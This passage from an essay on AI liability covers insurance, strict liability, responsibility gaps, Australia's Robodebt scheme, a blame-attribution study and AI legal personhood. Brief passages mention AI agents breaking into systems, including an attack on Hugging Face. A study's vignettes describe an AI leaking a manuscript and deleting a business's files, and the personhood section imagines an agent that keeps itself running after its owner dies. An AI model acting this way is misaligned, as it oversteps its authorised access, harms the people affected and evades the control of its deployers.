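According to Trout, few insurance policies mentioned AI at the end of 2025, so insurers and their customers had to work out whether older wording applied. Professional liability policies for technology companies might cover careless errors by an AI agent, such as giving wrong information or introducing a bug. General liability policies might cover an injury from a machine that an agent controlled, and a few cyber policies might cover a security hole it created. Brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, partly because courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour.

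Insurers had begun to remove that ambiguity. Some were writing AI exclusions into their policies, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. A few others were starting to sell policies that explicitly cover AI losses. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is part of this new market and stands to gain if more AI developers have to buy insurance.

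Very large losses are mostly uninsured. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for each underlying error, so with a $5 million limit, 50 lawsuits over one data breach would bring only $5 million in total. Insurers have good reason to be careful with AI, because a faulty update to a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week, whereas fires in different towns rarely cause so many claims at once.

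Whether insurance makes companies safer depends on the insurer. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that tests how well cars protect people in crashes. In other markets, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers or helped customers hide information that could be used against them in court. Trout proposes requiring a few leading developers to insure against the catastrophic accidents that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one mutual insurer they jointly own, so that each has a reason to check the others' precautions. The proposal would bar a developer from using an insurer that it wholly owns, because the developer would just be insuring itself. The scheme has limits, however. The cover would probably stop at around $20 billion, and politicians might treat the scheme as a substitute for regulation.

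### Liability or rules in advance?

In May 2024, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly be a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability deals directly with the core problem.

Shavell's analysis supports Weil where a company can pay for the harm. A regulator who orders a precaution has to know what it costs and how well it works, and the company usually knows both better. Strict liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Courts also act only after an accident, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones.

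Those advantages matter much less when the harm is too large to pay for. Take a company worth $50 billion whose AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. A $20 million precaution would halve the chance. It would reduce total expected harm by $50 million but the company's own expected loss by only $2.5 million, so the company won't take it voluntarily. A regulator who underestimated the danger by half would still be right to require it.

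After the company complies with a safety rule, $50 million of expected harm remains each year, and the rule doesn't make the company pay for it. Shavell points out that a tax equal to the expected harm could make the company pay even where liability can't, because the company can afford $50 million every year but not $1 trillion once. Setting the tax would require guessing the same very small probability as setting Weil's punitive damages.

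For disasters on this scale, van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument, and Weil's concessions about disasters that come without warning support it. Liability works better for harms like the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI knew more than any regulator about its test network and could pay for the damage.

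## Can anyone be blamed when many people each did a small part?

A court can make a company pay for damage without deciding whether any particular person behaved badly, but people who have been hurt often want to know whether anyone did. Some philosophers think that, with certain machines, nobody behaved badly even though the harm looks like somebody's fault.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this argument its best-known form. In outline:

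1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The maker of a learning machine lacks both, because the machine keeps changing its own behaviour in use.
3. The operator lacks them too, if the machine works too fast to supervise or has information that the operator doesn't.
4. The machine can't be responsible either, which Matthias takes for granted.
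5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted this wait. It couldn't have removed such errors either, because the lift learns by trying things that sometimes don't work. Matthias thought society would be unwilling to give up such machines, so it would have to deal with the responsibility gap.

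The argument treats moral responsibility and legal liability as the same thing, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Strict liability requires neither control nor foresight, so a legislature can close the legal part of the gap by passing a statute, though the moral part would remain. California has already barred defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy.

In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual didn't warn of the dangers, but treats this as a separate issue. Several replies imply that it is the main issue.

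### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) had already described a different difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. These officials may have had plenty of control and foresight, but it is hard to separate one person's share from another's.

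The packaging plant has this problem because the engineers, the production manager and the company all contributed to the overflow, and each can say that the trout would have lived if one of the others had acted differently. But none of them is in the position of Matthias's lift manufacturer, because any of them could have asked where the dirty water would go.

The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. At the plant, the engineer could be responsible for the missing variable and the manager for the target, with nobody responsible for the river as a whole.

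Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, thinks two common excuses are weaker than they sound. We may find no one who caused a massive oil spill, but still find several people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. An executive also can't plead ignorance just because she didn't foresee what a particular subordinate would do, since some patterns of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them. Thompson accepts that after we have blamed everyone for their own mistakes, the total blame can still seem too small for the harm.

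### Does choosing to use the machine count as control?

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the claim that the people in charge lack control. Suppose an autonomous drone, ordered to engage legitimate targets, bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Himmelreich counts a commander as controlling an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if she gave an order and wouldn't happen if she didn't. By this test, she controls whether a drone that might bomb surrendering soldiers is overhead, but not whether it bombs these particular soldiers. If such drones make this mistake on one mission in 500, a commander who orders 500 missions can't predict which one will go wrong, but she chooses to take the risk each time she orders one.

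Matthias anticipated a similar point and replied that statistics don't help, since knowing that 97% of lifts work well doesn't rule out an error. That reply is weak, because we blame drunk drivers for taking a risk even though they can't predict which journey will end in a crash.

Himmelreich deliberately leaves foresight aside. But if foreseeing the type of harm is enough, as it was in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, many developers and deployers of AI agents also meet the foresight condition.

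The hardest cases are those where the risk was worth taking and everyone was careful. Himmelreich holds that responsibility needn't include blame, so a commander might owe an explanation, and perhaps an apology, without deserving punishment. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either the harm was blameless, like many ordinary accidents, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for allowing too much risk. This seems right for the AI agents in use today, because somebody chose to deploy them and we can ask whether that choice was reasonable.

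Daniel Tigard reaches a similar conclusion in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* by asking what blame is for. In a passage quoted in *Find the Gap*, Tigard writes that when we hold people to account, we often "want to see that the future is better than the past". We can demand this of the people behind a system even if none of them could have prevented the harm. This gives us a reason to keep asking questions, but it replaces Matthias's problem more than it solves it. A mother whose child is injured by a robot may want to know if someone wronged her child, and she can't learn that from a promise to update the software.

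### Three reasons not to worry about the gap

Other replies accept that nobody may be to blame, or that no individual is, and dispute how much this matters.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to explain why the gaps are a problem. If strict liability or insurance pays the victim, the most urgent practical need is met, and the threat of having to pay can still make companies careful. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no sense, like a calamity that bothers no one. But the meaning of the words can't show that such gaps are bad. A better objection is that victims also want an explanation, and sometimes condemnation, which money doesn't provide.

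In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Whichever patient she chooses, she may feel for years that she wronged the other. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to live with that feeling. This is a good argument about choices in which every option is terrible, although somebody still has to write the rule that the machine follows. It doesn't excuse the packaging plant, which could simply have stopped the presses.

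In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organisations can be blamed as well as individuals. An organisation can be responsible in its own right, they argue, if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and weigh the options, and controls which one it takes. Many companies and government departments meet these conditions. They have procedures for gathering evidence and making decisions, and they can go on acting in the same way after every member has been replaced.

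Their argument closes much of the gap, but Thompson explains why it can't be the whole answer. When we hold an organisation responsible, its members bear many of the consequences. If we blame only the organisation, we also have to treat its members as all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each did.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a real case to which these arguments apply. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to claim money back from people who had received welfare. Centrelink, the payments agency within the Department of Human Services, had long compared the earnings people reported with tax records, and its staff had investigated the differences. Under Robodebt, software made the comparison, sent people letters asking them to explain any discrepancy, and calculated a debt if they didn't provide evidence.

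The calculation often relied on averaging. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits. The tax office recorded only her annual income of A$26,000, which the system spread evenly over 26 fortnights. It therefore counted A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had earned nothing, and calculated that Centrelink had overpaid her, which left her with a debt if she couldn't find her old payslips.

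In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that debts calculated this way wouldn't comply with the law. A Cabinet committee still approved the scheme for the 2015–16 budget, based on a proposal that didn't mention averaging or any need to change the law. Centrelink had been investigating about 20,000 discrepancies a year, but at the scheme's peak it started about that many investigations every week.

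In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The federal judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the outstanding debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, an average of less than A$300 for each person who had paid. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

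In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and criticised individuals. It found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the legal problem had apparently gone away. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, had done nothing of substance when she learned of information suggesting the scheme was illegal. In a sealed chapter, it referred people for further investigation.

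In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It could penalise only those still working in the public service. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, but investigated them after its inspector criticised how it had made that decision. The commission published its findings on 11 March 2026.

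| Who | Part in Robodebt | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison, minister | Took the proposal to Cabinet | Criticism from the Royal Commission, no finding of corruption |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Ran the department that operated it | Breaches of the code of conduct, no finding of corruption |
| Mark Withnell, general manager at Human Services | Misled Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet submission | Finding of serious corrupt conduct, no referral to prosecutors |
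| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary of Social Services | Misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017 | Finding of serious corrupt conduct, no referral to prosecutors |
| Australian government | Claimed and collected the money | Refunds and two settlements |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains why the Commission didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. The Commission held interviews and private hearings with more than 40 witnesses, but key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial. The remaining admissible evidence wasn't strong enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

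### What Robodebt shows about the arguments

Robodebt didn't have the responsibility gap that Matthias describes. Income averaging is fixed arithmetic that a clerk could check, the system didn't change through learning while in use, and government lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme started. Automation made the harm much larger because it removed the staff who would have noticed that a woman had no wages while she was out of work.

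Robodebt fits the problem of many hands much better. One department was responsible for the law and another for the software, and the minister could blame both. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the anti-corruption investigation blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading. That doesn't contradict the Royal Commission, which examined whether he had done his job properly, not whether he was corrupt. But it shows how much the answer depends on what an inquiry has the power to examine.

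The case also raises the question of whether compensation is enough. In 2017, Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne. After the 2026 findings, she called the decision not to pursue criminal charges "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026). ACOSS (2026), the national council of welfare organisations, said the findings would be devastating for the people the scheme had harmed. Both responses came after the refunds and both settlements. They suggest that compensation doesn't settle everything, though they don't prove that anyone deserved prison.

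Blaming the organisation also has a drawback in this case. The Australian government was clearly responsible, and it paid, but the money came from taxpayers, including the people it had wrongly pursued.

### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the writer Dan Davies calls such arrangements "accountability sinks". An accountability sink separates the people affected by a decision from anyone who could change it, usually by leaving the decision to a rule book or a computer. A passenger whose flight is cancelled can complain to the gate agent, but the agent can't change the airline's policy, and whoever wrote the policy never hears the complaint. Davies is concerned more with information than with blame, because when complaints don't reach the people who set policy, the organisation doesn't find out that it is making mistakes.

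Much of Robodebt matches this description. The system directed people to a website, and the early letters didn't give the phone number of the team that handled these cases. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that debts based on averaging had no legal basis. An appeal would have produced a public ruling, but the government didn't appeal and kept sending out debts calculated the same way.

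But the idea can make the failure sound more impersonal than it was. Information about the problem did get through. Lawyers put it in writing, the Ombudsman asked about it, and a tribunal ruled on it. The scheme continued partly because Withnell and Wilson intentionally misled the people who were asking, and partly because more senior people didn't act on what they knew. "Accountability sink" usefully describes what claimants experienced but doesn't explain well why the scheme lasted four years. An investigator who finds such a sink should also ask who built it and who kept it working.

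Thompson makes the same complaint about the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals and listed causes such as a "failure of imagination". Thompson's practical objection is that nobody can redesign a job without knowing what the person in it did or failed to do.

### Whom people blame

People don't necessarily assign blame according to these arguments. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human and an automated driver shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. In other experiments, people judged automated drivers more harshly, so the result seems to depend on the comparison. When Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked who should answer for harm caused by machines, people named both developers and users but expected developers to pay more.

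The November 2026 study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* looked at what happens when people want to blame an AI system but the law won't let them. Its 199 American participants each judged two of four stories, in which:

- fraudsters used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping
- a man with kidney problems followed a diet plan that a friend had got from a chatbot
- an AI system leaked an author's manuscript
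- an AI system deleted a business's files.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, its deployer and its user. They then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault and divided the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. How much they gave it was largely unrelated to how humanlike they considered the AI systems they used. Three participants divided the fault over the manuscript identically, giving 10% to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows what each of them did next. The last column shows the most that an author who had lost $100,000 could then recover if the law deducts the author's own share of the fault.

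| Participant | Author | Deployer | User | Most the author can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The first participant moved all of the AI's fault to its deployer. The second kept the other three parties' shares in proportion. The third increased the author's and the user's shares and reduced the deployer's, though the facts had not changed.

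Participants gave the AI some fault in 97 judgments. In 71 of these (73%), some of the AI's share went to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it going to the deployer. But expecting the deployer to absorb the whole share assumes that a deployer should answer for everything its AI does. If we count only cases where the victim or user ended up with more than a proportional share, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is safer to quote, but even it may be somewhat high, because some people change their answers when asked again and the study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

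The study also tested whether people adjust the shares of fault they assign to get the result they want. Some participants learned of rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change how much money is owed if it crosses a threshold. Only 10 of their 258 judgments crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that hadn't learned of those rules. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for everything, and justified the change by assuming something that wasn't in the story.

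Real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other, so these percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. The result still matters because some of the blame in this experiment went to the person who had been hurt, whereas Elish's moral crumple zone describes blame that falls on the nearest operator.

### Naming someone in advance

If it is hard to find the responsible person after an accident, the law can name one beforehand. Thompson recommends this for organisations in general. After a failure, investigators should identify both individual mistakes and structural defects, and the organisation should then appoint particular people to monitor the structure and correct it. Thompson admits that this involves even more people, but if the structure fails again, everyone will know whose job it was to fix it.

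Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does something similar for self-driving cars. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and answer to the regulator for how the car drives. The company must show that it is of good repute and has enough money. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for speeding or dangerous driving while the system is in control, but must take over when the car gives a proper warning. The company must also nominate an individual responsible for the safety information it gives the regulator, and that person can be prosecuted if the information is false or incomplete. In 2025 the government expected the full system to start in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it works.

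Parliament created the senior managers regime in British finance after the 2008 financial crisis, when senior bankers had often escaped penalties by saying they didn't know what was happening below them. Since 2016, banks have had to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

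In one case under this regime, the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new system in 2018, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't done enough to check that the supplier running the work was ready. Abarca hadn't written the software, but he was responsible under the regime for overseeing the supplier.

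Robodebt suggests why the "reasonable steps" test matters as much as naming a responsible person. Formal responsibility was clear in Australia, since each department had a head who answered to a minister, but there was no penalty that fitted what most of them had done. The anti-corruption investigation had to decide whether Campbell's conduct was corrupt, and it concluded that it wasn't. A regulator applying the British test would have asked what she did after learning that the scheme might be unlawful, a question the Royal Commission had already answered.

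Naming a responsible person can also go wrong, because a company could choose a junior manager with no power to delay a product and so create a scapegoat in advance. The named person therefore needs the authority to stop the system, the information to know when to stop it, and enough seniority to do so without losing their job. A rule that every AI agent must have a named operator also doesn't prevent operators who ignore the rule from running agents anonymously.

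### Making the AI system a legal person

Some writers would let courts act against an AI agent itself when there is no person to sue. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. A society could let an AI agent be sued, for example, without letting it vote or deciding whether it is conscious. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies, so nobody is left to sue if it then harms someone.

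One proposal is modeled on maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it did. The law targets the ship because its owners may be hidden behind foreign companies. In the same way, a court might seize an AI agent's funds or shut down its software.

The comparison with ships is weaker than it looks because a ship is valuable and can't be copied, so its owner usually turns up in court to get it back. The owner of an AI agent can abandon it and start another copy the same afternoon. Personhood could also protect companies that do have money. If the packaging company could register its planning software as a separate person with $5,000 in the bank, the fish farm might collect only $5,000 for its $60,000 of trout. To prevent that, a legislature would have to require insurance or a minimum balance, and it could impose the same requirement on the company without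 making the software a person. Leibo and colleagues think the case for personhood is strongest for agents whose owners are dead or untraceable, since it wouldn't help anyone escape liability. Even then, a court could get much the same result if it had the power to freeze the agent's accounts and order its host to switch it off.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the law treat AI agents first as objects, later as something like children, and eventually as responsible individuals. The paper, written in August after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, argues that responsibility could extend to the agents where tracing it to people becomes impractical. But the attack on Hugging Face is a poor example of this, because investigators reconstructed much of what the agents did from their logs, and the open questions are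 about what people at OpenAI knew and decided.

Lawmakers have mostly rejected legal personhood for AI systems. The European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" in 2017, but said in 2020 that AI systems didn't need legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule it out. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends the idea that AI systems could deserve blame themselves, which would remove one of the assumptions behind Matthias's responsibility gap. Even if that is right, blaming the software wouldn't compensate anyone, and it would give the people who deployed it another way to deflect blame.
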